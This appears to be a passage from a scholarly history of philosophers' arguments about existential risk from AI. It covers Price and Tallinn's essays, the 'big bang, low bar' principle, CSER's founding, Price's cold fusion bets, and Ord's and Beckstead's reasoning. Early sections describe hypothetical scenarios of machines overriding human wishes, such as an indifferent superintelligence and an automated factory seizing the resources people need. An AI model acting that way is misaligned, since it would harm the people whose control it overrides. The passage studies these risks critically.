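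The article begins with the objection that AI had a long record of disappointment. Price and Tallinn answered that people could once have said the same about heavier-than-air flight. Birds showed that flight was possible, just as brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, so a sceptic needs a reason to think human technology can never do what nature has done. They added that computing power was growing fast and that machines kept taking over tasks, from chess to driving, that people had thought only humans could do. They wrote that "a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line seem destined to intersect". This argument is weaker than the one about birds, because a curve can keep rising towards a limit below the line and never reach it, as McDermott's series of shrinking gains, published the same year, shows.

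Price and Tallinn worried more about machines that write programs than about machines that play chess or drive cars. Once computers wrote programs better than people, the speed of human thought and conversation would no longer limit technological progress. Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they feared indifferent machines more than hostile ones, because human values come from a particular evolutionary history that machines don't share. Their example was gorillas, which are dying out mainly because humans control their environment, although most humans have nothing against them.

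The comparison with gorillas shows that a more intelligent species can ruin a weaker one without hating it. But it leaves out an important difference, that gorillas did not design humans. Price and Tallinn relied on this difference in their conclusion, writing that hundreds of developers and scientists were still assembling the future of AI piece by piece and could make it safer.

They attributed the most alarming claims to "the pessimists" and used the heading "The pessimists might be wrong!" They argued that suspicion would be sensible even if people had good reason to think the risk was very small, and that nobody yet knew enough to be confident even of that. They asked readers to stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and to support research on making them safe, and they recommended Chalmers's 2010 paper for a thorough analysis.

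### The argument of the 2013 essay

In the *New York Times* on 27 January 2013, Price gave an argument of his own. By existential risks he meant threats to the human species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which includes asteroids. The argument has three premises:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology.
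2. That intelligence makes people who they are and accounts for their success.
3. Technology will probably let people get around the biological limits, either by changing their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price supported the first premise by listing the constraints on the brain's evolution. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on very little energy, survive the knocks of a mobile life, and be reachable from earlier forms by mutation and selection. Engineers face none of these limits. He compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji. People have lived on this single peak for hundreds of generations and dominate the landscape from it. He argued that if technology can raise the mountain, change its shape or build higher ones nearby, the most important constant in human life is no longer fixed.

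Price's argument requires less than Chalmers's, which depends on each generation of machines designing a better one, and therefore on his proportionality thesis. Price needed only machines that do what brains do, much faster and better, however people come to build them. As a result, his argument doesn't indicate how fast the change would be, and the speed affects how much chance people would have to correct their mistakes.

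The second premise is less secure than it looks. Price wrote that human intelligence has been nearly constant for many thousands of years, but also that people have recently become much better at controlling their environment. Nearly constant intelligence can't explain that recent improvement, so most of it must come from what people have accumulated and shared, such as writing, science and industry. Price allowed in passing that cultural inheritance may play a role. A machine more intelligent than any person would therefore not automatically have more power than humanity. It might still gain that power quickly, since a machine that can read could start with most of what people have written down.

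### What intelligence does

Price considered the third premise the most contested. Some critics said that nobody knows what intelligence is, so the claim that machines will have more of it is unclear. Price gave what he called a pragmatist's answer: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Humans differ from other species in being much better at controlling their environment. One can ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might do this better still, perhaps vastly better.

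Price gave the same answer to people who see a fundamental difference between minds and computers. Machines that never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, he argued, might still control the planet more effectively than people do. His example was an automated furniture factory that discovers it can produce far more by taking over resources that people need to survive. Such a factory would be dangerous whether or not it could do philosophy. By 2026, Chalmers was saying that AI systems were at least as good as an average person even at philosophy.

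Chalmers had similarly defined intelligence by behaviour in 2010, but Price's version is more useful for judging danger because it names the behaviour that matters, which is control. However, "control" covers very different things. Price thought it clear that machines already control things in some sense, since they drive cars. But a self-driving car still goes where its passenger wants, whereas the furniture factory overrides what people want. Machines' ability to drive cars is not much evidence that they will override people, which also depends on their goals and on how much people let them run.

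Price then offered two more direct replies. In the "blow to the head", he pointed out that whatever biology did to make humans intelligent, most of it is inside our skulls, where scientists can examine it. Anyone who understood how it works would know, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. He conceded that biology might have reached some fundamental maximum, or that working out its methods might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, but asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on that.

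In the "blow from below", Price asked sceptics how far they thought machines could get in matching what animals do. Could a machine do what a fish does, or an early mammal? Price argued that wherever sceptics drew the line, they had to say what biology did next that no machine could possibly do, and he had no idea what that could be.

Both replies work well against someone who thinks machines could never match people. A sceptic about timing can accept both, because something can be possible in principle and still be centuries away. A sceptic might also say that there is no sharp line, and that each further step is much harder than the last. Price's remark about grandchildren is the only part of his case that addresses these sceptics. In it, he appeals to what they stand to lose without discussing how likely that loss is.

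### How worried Price was

Price claimed no great expertise in AI and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, though he added that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic. But he thought there were strong reasons to believe that intelligence would soon escape the constraints of biology, and that this would be one of the most significant moments in human history. He saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through it in reasonable shape, and he thought this was cause for concern.

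The essay gives no probability. Around 2017, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price called the existential risks from AI and from synthetic biology "certainly non negligible" and guessed that each was between zero and 10% this century. He added that he was a philosopher, not an expert, and that most of his estimate came from talking to people who knew more. A range that includes zero doesn't fit well with "non negligible", so the figure probably reflects his uncertainty more than the size of the risk.

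In the same interview, he said AI worried him more than the other risks when he thought about his grandchildren. He believed people were still nowhere near artificial general intelligence, and noted that expert forecasts ranged from about thirty years to more than a century. He called himself a "mindful optimist", meaning someone who expects things to go well if enough people work at it.

Price ended the 2013 essay with a comparison he credited to Tallinn. Most people agree that wearing a seat belt makes sense, even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes things worse. Many still don't wear one in taxis, perhaps because they are optimists, think caution isn't cool, or don't want to offend the driver. Price suspected that people avoid thinking about catastrophic risk for similar reasons.

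The comparison with seat belts is fair as far as motives go, but wearing a seat belt is almost no burden, and there is plenty of evidence from crashes that belts work. In 2013, nobody knew what the equivalent for AI was. Price could answer that this is a reason to look for one, which is what he wanted CSER to do.

### From a lack of confidence to a cause for concern

Price's essay needed more support for the step from lacking compelling grounds for confidence to deserving public concern. People lack such grounds about many things, such as whether a new restaurant will survive the year, and few of these deserve public concern. Price and Tallinn had hinted at what was missing when they wrote that people take uncertainty very seriously "when a lot is at stake". Price developed this into a principle a decade later in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which became a 2024 article in *Royal Society Open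 Science*.

According to the "big bang, low bar" principle, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price hoped the phrase would become as familiar as "correlation is not causation." He took the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued that people are responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong. A hospital emergency room tries to avoid false negatives, or real dangers wrongly dismissed, so it tests many healthy people with chest pain in order to miss very few heart attacks. A criminal court tries to avoid false positives, so it lets some guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones.

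Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. They argued against the launch for hours, but their managers gave in to pressure from NASA. NASA's management had told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Price chose the example with hindsight, though, and engineers' warnings tend to be forgotten when the launch goes well.

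Price wanted a much stricter standard for AI than NASA's, and suggested that of commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day. If there are about three serious accidents a year, that is one in roughly 12 million flights, which Price rounded to one in 10 million. He offered this as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a looser example of negligible risk, less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, per century.

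Price's figure is a risk per flight, and it isn't obvious what counts as a flight for AI. If the whole development of AI counts as one flight, the limit on the total risk is one in 10 million. If each new system counts as a flight, a thousand systems at the limit would together carry a risk of about one in 10,000.

The figure is also far too generous if the principle applies strictly. Suppose each serious air accident kills 100 people. Three accidents a year then cause 300 deaths over 36.5 million flights, or about 0.000008 expected deaths per flight. A disaster that would kill eight billion people has the same expected toll if its probability is about one in 10¹⁵. That is roughly a hundred million times lower than Price's limit, and nobody could show that any powerful new technology was that safe.

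### The burden of proof

Price argued that the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss concern about AI, because wrongly dismissing the danger would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it. The prosecution carries the burden in a criminal trial for a similar reason, since convicting an innocent person is so bad. He recommended scepticism about overly dismissive experts, even those in AI, and asked whether they had realistically estimated the chance that they were wrong.

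In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price first responded that July in *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director (Price and Connelly, 2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, and argued that *Nature* could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty required. They said they were not taking a side on whether the danger was real.

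*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a more careful argument for leaving the distant danger aside. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, and there are already good reasons to reduce that frailty, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The paper notes that the last step is debatable, and Price's principle shows why. Work on present problems might well reduce the danger, but Price would ask whether it reduced the danger enough.

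It is hard to see how anyone could meet the burden Price described. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains the difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability of an event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before their scores were likely to show which was better. A forecaster's record therefore can't establish that a risk is one in 10 million rather than one in 100. A theoretical proof of safety wouldn't be enough either because, as Bostrom and Ord had argued, the proof might contain a mistake.

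### Whether the bar lets in too many dangers

If almost nothing falls below the bar, the principle seems to require taking every imaginable catastrophe seriously. The same essay on forecasting points out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. If its two authors announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and the essay argues that forecasts of extinction from AI should be treated the same way. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, had acknowledged that fringe ideas have failed far more often than they have turned out to be right.

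Price discussed this problem in the journal version, but not in the article with Connelly. He linked it to Pascal's mugging and imagined an exasperated NASA official asking whether the engineers ever wanted to launch. He called the objection reasonable, but replied that a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, who in this case included leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell. He added that the probabilities people had claimed for an AI disaster were "very far from tiny".

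The appeal to expertise would rule out the aliens, but it fits awkwardly with Price's other work. In 2022 he argued that warnings of new catastrophes may come from mavericks whom respectable scientists ignore, and a rule that counts only leading experts would exclude them. In the 2013 essay, he also mentioned evidence that experts in many fields predict little better than chance.

His other reply depends on the estimated probabilities. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and forecasters with strong records gave 0.38%. Even the lower figure is 38,000 times Price's limit. But in the essay on forecasting, these results are evidence against relying on such estimates, because they varied by a factor of at least 100 and rested on speculation. If they are only guesses, they can't show that the risk from AI differs from the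 mugger's promises.

Price makes a better case in a funding application he and his colleagues wrote around 2015. They said that many of the possibilities would turn out to be negligible, but that "the net needs to be cast widely in the first instance". On this view, the bar is low only for investigating a possibility, because investigating takes few resources and most of the false alarms can be dismissed afterwards. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of the cold fusion dispute, uses the principle in this way to decide how long a claim should remain under consideration.

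This reply can be made more exact, because how probable a danger must be to justify action depends on what the action costs. If a life is worth $5 million, eight billion lives are worth $4 × 10¹⁶. A $10 million research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would then be worth its cost if the probability of disaster were above about one in 4 million. A slowdown of the whole industry that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would need a probability above one in 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, but the two decisions would need different thresholds.

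Critics of precaution usually object to expensive measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk on the grounds that the benefits of progress are certain and there is no consensus on the danger. It also cites Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Sunstein's exception is close to Price's principle, but it leaves open how much that margin may cost.

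In 2012 and 2013, Price was asking for research and attention, which were modest requests. By the time of the Templeton interview, he also thought people should keep in mind that AI might need international regulation. Regulation is a bigger demand, and the low bar that justifies research isn't enough to justify it.

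## Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the use of reputation

Price also wanted an institution for this research, so he founded CSER with Rees and Tallinn. The three thought scholars were neglecting some serious risks partly because the subjects sounded disreputable. They hoped the reputations of Cambridge and the centre's well-known supporters would change this.

### From a public lecture to a research centre

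Price arranged for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy to invite Tallinn to give a public lecture in February 2012. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, Price (2024) recalled that some of the hosts worried that AI risk was too "way out" for their distinguished lecture series. Hebden writes that Price, Rees and Tallinn agreed to set up CSER when they met during this visit. They discussed the plans that spring and launched a website in June.

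The university announced the project to the press in November 2012. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) covered runaway robots, nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change, and quoted Rees on "threats to our very existence stemming from human activity". The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) was less respectful, describing a plan "(believe it or not)" to study robots taking over the world, "Terminator style".

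The publicity reached people who had missed an earlier announcement. Luke Muehlhauser had announced the centre in April on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, but *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a later post there, came from someone who had first heard of the centre less than an hour earlier.

In its first few years, reputation was most of what CSER had to offer. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* explained in 2013 that the centre had founders and advisers but no premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later its executive director, had joined in November 2012 to build it up. In April 2015 Hebden still described it as a network of people without a physical home.

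### The plan for a counterweight

In 2022, Price gave the fullest account of the founders' thinking. In one of their early conversations, he told Rees that people regarded some of the centre's proposed subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might not be getting the attention they deserved. They decided that CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", pushing neglected subjects towards respectability.

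Price wrote this ten years after the conversation, in a chapter about how reputation distorts science, so he had a reason to remember it this way. But his statements at the time are consistent with it. In the University of Cambridge announcement of November 2012, he accepted that some of the ideas seemed like science fiction. He thought it would be "an additional danger" if "sociological reasons" kept real risks outside serious investigation, and asked what better place there was than Cambridge to give them academic respectability. Two months later, he wrote in the *New York Times* that worrying about catastrophic risk might have "image problems". In 2015 he told Hebden that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness".

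None of these remarks confirms the exchange with Rees, but together they show that Price had the strategy from the beginning. They also differ in emphasis. In 2012 he spoke of the respectability that these issues "deserve", which seems to assume that they needed attention. In 2022 he wrote that the centre would help to determine which neglected risks needed attention and which could safely be ignored.

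### Advisers and money

By September 2014 the centre's advisers included the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the businessman Elon Musk, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014). In a later interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh also named the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the economist Partha Dasgupta, Nick Bostrom, and Bill Sutherland, who advised on the loss of species.

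Bostrom was the only philosopher among these seven. Philosophers had supplied much of the argument about AI, and Price had brought the founders together, but most of the fame CSER drew on belonged to people from physics and business.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had to raise the centre's money himself. He told Hebden that people wrongly imagined the university would simply pay for a centre with celebrated founders. By spring 2015, grants and individual donors had provided enough for three postdoctoral researchers. That year the Templeton World Charity Foundation also agreed to fund a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of the project's five parts was about reputation in science, so the founders' theory about why people neglected these risks became a research topic.

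In the same year, Price led a group that won £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, a profile of Price on his retirement, the new centre involved Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and approached AI from a somewhat more positive angle than CSER did. Price was the new centre's academic director from 2016 to 2021.

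### How a reputation trap works

Price calls a subject a reputation trap when it is so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing. Researchers outside the trap stay away because they fear for their careers. Other scientists ignore the results of those inside, however good, because those researchers have already lost their credibility. Price thinks the reasoning can become circular, with scientists dismissing new experiments because they consider the subject pseudoscience, and considering it pseudoscience because earlier experiments failed.

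The trap can also make a field worse. *Gatekeeping* quotes a 1994 essay on cold fusion by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of that dispute. He wrote that respectable journals almost never published the field's papers, so the work didn't get the usual outside criticism. People in the field also avoided criticising each other, for fear of helping their opponents. In these conditions, he wrote, "crackpots flourish", which gives everyone else a better reason to stay away.

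Price accepts that such traps usually help scientists work without constantly reopening settled questions, and he doesn't want to abolish them altogether. They sometimes exclude an idea that is right, but science tends to correct the mistake eventually. He mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed for proposing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize. Patients presumably waited longer than necessary for better treatment. If a maverick instead noticed a new way for a pandemic to start, the same delay might cost millions of lives.

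He therefore thinks the traps are harmful where wrongly dismissing an idea would do great harm and wrongly taking it seriously would do little. This doesn't cover every fringe idea. Suppose one such idea in a hundred is right, and a proper investigation costs $10 million. Scientists would have to spend about $1 billion for each correct idea they found. That would be well worth spending on a warning that prevented a pandemic, but it is far too much for most discoveries.

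In 2017 CSER held a workshop on this problem, where researchers who felt their work had damaged their standing spoke about nanotechnology, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. The organisers asked whether science could "engineer a Maverick Room", a place where such researchers would be heard.

### Cold fusion as a test

Cold fusion is Price's main example. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Fusion normally requires temperatures like those inside stars. Fleischmann and Pons reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, which, if real, promised cheap and clean energy. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within about a year most scientists had dismissed it.

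Price became interested again in 2011, when a physicist friend joked on Facebook about two claims from Italy. A large team had apparently measured particles travelling faster than light, and an engineer called Andrea Rossi said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend found the particle claim more believable because respectable scientists had done the work. Price found Rossi's more believable because cold fusion required only an unknown way of releasing energy that everyone agreed was there, while the particle claim contradicted relativity. They bet a dinner on it. The particle result came from a badly connected optical cable, and Rossi never proved his claim.

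In December 2015, Price argued in the online magazine *Aeon* that scientists should look at cold fusion again. Several critics then bet against him at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or the Californian company Brillouin Energy produced evidence that made it more than 50% likely that their device generated substantial excess heat. In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had failed and noted some evidence of dishonesty. But he thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had succeeded, mainly because of three reports by a tester at the research institute SRI International.

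By his account, three physicists judged the bets a few months later and decided against him on both devices. They were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention. Other people who examined cold fusion also gave different answers to these two questions, as Price reports:

| Who examined it | Was the evidence convincing? | Was it worth more research? |
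|---|---|---|
| 18 reviewers for the US Department of Energy, 2004 | One was completely convinced, and a third were at least somewhat convinced | Nearly all said agencies should consider well-designed proposals |
| Researchers funded by Google, 2019 | They found no evidence of cold fusion | Yes, because they could not create all the conditions it was supposed to need |
| The three judges of Price's bets, 2019 | Not above 50% for either device | More open to this than some of his opponents |

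The Energy Department's reviewers are the best evidence for Price's view, because he didn't choose them and he describes them as rather sceptical. Their answers suggest that the scientists who refused even to look were more confident than the evidence allowed, though not that cold fusion works.

There is also some evidence from people other than Price that the trap was real. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that reopened the subject, said that researchers had considered it "a career ender". Price's own example of a physicist vetoing his essay for an anthology of Australian science writing is less persuasive, because the physicist may have thought that the essay was wrong.

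### Coyne's criticism and Price's answer

Two days after the *Aeon* essay appeared, the biologist Jerry Coyne criticised it in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his website, Why Evolution Is True. Coyne admitted that the physics was beyond his expertise and that nobody could rule cold fusion out forever. But he argued that scientists had rushed to test the claim in 1989, that their tests had failed often enough to justify dismissing it, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. He also cited the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had pointed out that Rossi himself loaded, started and stopped the reactor in a supposedly independent test.

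Coyne thought cold fusion had the opposite of a reputation trap, since anyone who confirmed it would win a Nobel Prize. This doesn't quite answer Price, because the prize would reward only success, while the stigma affects everyone who tries. A young physicist who thinks the chance of success is 1% may sensibly choose another subject. Price's own proposal, a large prize for the first reliable replication, has the same problem, although a prize from a respected body might make the work look more respectable.

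Coyne also objected to Price's comparison with Galileo, because cranks far outnumber neglected geniuses. He suspected that the Templeton foundation, which had supported Price's work, liked the essay because it criticised the scientific establishment. Coyne's point about cranks is good, and Price accepts it, but his suspicion about Templeton has no bearing on whether Price was right.

In 2019, Price answered his critics generally by saying that they had confused two questions. He was asking whether cold fusion deserved serious attention, and he thought a 5% chance of new physics, let alone clean energy, would be more than enough. He could not see what his critics knew that would justify a much lower estimate. This is a fair defence of his main claim, and the Energy Department's reviewers support it.

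But Price went well beyond that claim. He had called Brillouin's success much more likely than not shortly before the judges disagreed with him. In 2022 he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, based on a timeline from its website. He reasoned that the claims had to be true, mistaken or dishonest, that dishonesty was very unlikely, and that a mistake was fairly unlikely. He had defended Brillouin in much the same way, without convincing the judges. A Japanese business website had reported that Clean Planet's partner would make a prototype boiler in 2022 and sell boilers in 2023. In an essay he was writing in summer 2023, Price still described only a collaboration to develop prototypes.

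Price began with a modest case that AI risk deserved attention. He then spent years reading the field's work and meeting its researchers, and became much more confident than the judges he had agreed to. This record is a warning that people who give an idea a hearing also need a way to decide against it. It doesn't show that Price was wrong about AI, and he never claimed to know that AI would be disastrous.

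### Whether it is legitimate to lend a reputation

Hawking's reputation came from his work on black holes, which gave him no special knowledge of AI. His name on a list of advisers was therefore not evidence that an AI disaster was likely.

The founders could answer that a bad reputation isn't evidence either. If academics ignored AI risk because it reminded them of science fiction, a respected supporter would only be offsetting one irrelevant influence with another. People also don't have time to read every argument, so when an eminent scientist risks some of their standing on a subject, others have a reason to read about it, though not to believe it.

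Cold fusion shows how effective this can be, and why it is risky. The field gained standing from Google's involvement even though the company spent $10 million and found no sign of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Price wrote that the consequences for the field's reputation were "immediate and strongly positive". The European Union gave about €9.7 million to two projects, and the official description of one of them mentioned Google's interest. An American energy agency later awarded another $10 million.

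The spending can be defended, since it comes to roughly $30 million, about a tenth of one percent of the $25 billion that governments had committed to ITER, a large conventional fusion reactor. But false positives can do more harm than Price suggested. Rossi sued his American backers for an $89 million fee after they rejected his test results, and dropped the case only when they settled. One of Coyne's readers worried about a greater harm, that false hopes of a miracle energy source could lead governments to make bad decisions.

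Lending an idea one's reputation seems legitimate when it gets people to consider the idea and they then judge it on the evidence. CSER did something like this in March 2015, when it held a debate about experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that an accident could kill more than a billion people, and that each year of this work in a single laboratory was equivalent to at least 2,000 deaths. A one in 500,000 chance of a billion deaths gives that figure. Derek Smith, who had helped write one of the original studies, replied that the research was essential for knowing whether to prepare for a natural pandemic. CSER's reputation helped bring the two men together, but the audience could judge their arguments without relying on it.

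Using reputation to win agreement is harder to defend than using it to win attention. Someone who sees famous names beside an alarming claim may assume that those people have checked it. Price recognised this distinction in 2024, when he wrote that he was much more confident about the need to study AI risk and cold fusion than about what the studies would find. The founders also risked their own reputations. Coyne introduced Price on his blog as CSER's academic director, and one reader complained that a co-founder of the centre should have known better. A subject that depends on a few people's reputations can suffer when one of them backs a weak case on another subject.

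### What the university credits to the centre

In 2015 Price told Hebden that the plan was working, but in 2024 he wrote that it would be difficult to separate CSER's influence on the standing of AI risk from other causes. The University of Cambridge's 2021 statement, *Existential Risk*, gives the longest list of the centre's effects. The university wrote it for a national assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities get, so it had a strong incentive to present the centre favourably.

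The university reported that CSER had organised two international conferences and more than 35 workshops, and had advised new organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with existential risk. In Britain, CSER researchers worked with members of parliament to create a parliamentary group on future generations, following a recommendation in a 2018 paper from the centre. A coordinator of the group wrote that it "would not exist" without this research. The claim is plausible, since CSER staff helped to set up the group and ran its secretariat for the first year. Lord Bird, who led a campaign for a law to protect future generations, also credited the centre with making his draft bill possible.

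Some of the university's other claims are weaker. It included a 2014 Vatican workshop that Dasgupta, the centre's chair, had helped to organise, and linked the workshop to the Pope's 2015 letter on the environment. Dasgupta was already an eminent economist, so CSER may have gained more from his reputation than he did from the centre's.

The university's main claim about AI is that a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, led the AI company OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in early 2019. CSER had produced the report with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. It recommended more care in publishing research, and possibly assessing the risks beforehand. The university supported its claim with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations, but offered none from OpenAI, which may have had other reasons for the delay. The report was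 also about people using AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda, which is a different danger from the loss of control that had worried Tallinn in 2011.

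## Ethicists who came through effective altruism: Ord, Beckstead, MacAskill, Singer and Metzinger

Bostrom, Chalmers and Price came to AI risk from work on probability, the mind and time. Several other philosophers came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary names Toby Ord and William MacAskill as the movement's founders and writes that it originally concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms.

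MacAskill explained the basic idea of effective altruism in a 2025 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. People wouldn't invest in a company just because a stranger on the street asked them to. They would spend a lot of time looking for the best return, which they very rarely do when they give to charity.

Someone who compares charities in this way may soon start comparing problems. If it makes sense to ask whether a dollar does more good against blindness or intestinal worms, one can also ask whether it would do more against the risk of human extinction. That question is much harder, because nobody can count prevented extinctions the way doctors count cured patients.

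### Ord on how far to trust a proof of safety

Ord's early giving went to causes with easily counted results. His ideal charity treated blindness in poor countries for as little as $25 a person, according to *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, Lewis-Kraus's (2022) *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, quoted in the blog post *Effective Altruism* (2022). MacAskill considered it his "first big win" to convince Ord that deworming charities were worth supporting too.

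By October 2008 Ord was also writing about global catastrophes at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far people should trust a calculation that some disaster is extremely unlikely. They pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

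P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Bostrom took from this paper his example of a report that estimates the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Allowing for mistakes in the report raises the risk to about one in a million, because a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, times a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, gives 10⁻⁶. The case where the report is sound adds just under 10⁻⁹.

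An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical model implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill someone. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

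The paper's main examples are particle colliders, not AI. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

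Five years after Brookhaven's collider began running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. Physicists had been reassured that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

The Brookhaven case therefore shows the method's weak point too. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admitted that people have very little idea what this probability is. If it were one in a billion in their own example, the total risk of disaster would stay at about one in a billion.

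They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some critics thought might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the second term must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and his colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument. But someone could reasonably have started with an estimate well below 0.15%, since several speculative ideas in physics would all have to be true for the collider to cause a disaster.

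Their case is much stronger against extreme confidence. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who had analysed the collider's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that takes up Ord's point. If there is even a one in a million chance that such an analysis is wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times higher than Mangano's figure.

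Some people worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues answered that when no plausible mechanism connects an action to a disaster, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, so the two risks cancel out. They also applied the argument to their own paper. Even if there was a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be accepted at face value, the best estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

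This reasoning is less useful for AI than for colliders, because nobody has produced a calculation of very low AI risk that a hidden mistake could invalidate. It is still useful against confident dismissals of the risk. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that AI could never threaten humanity, and would put the danger at 5% if the argument is wrong. They should then put the risk at no less than 0.5%, though the formula doesn't test whether 5% was a sensible figure.

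### Beckstead's case for the far future

Ord's paper mentioned that the loss of all future generations might be the worst part of a global disaster, but left the question aside. Nick Beckstead made that question the subject of his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. His field was ethics, especially population ethics, which deals with how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. According to an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he had worked for the movement as director of research at Giving What We Can, which promotes donations to effective charities, and as a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and had just joined Bostrom's institute.

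The main argument of Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, goes like this:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things that people could do now would be expected to change humanity's long-term path by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the second and third steps are right, what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for that path.
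5. So what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for that path.

Beckstead did not think that making the future one millionth better in expectation was a ridiculously small improvement. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, it would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive in 2013.

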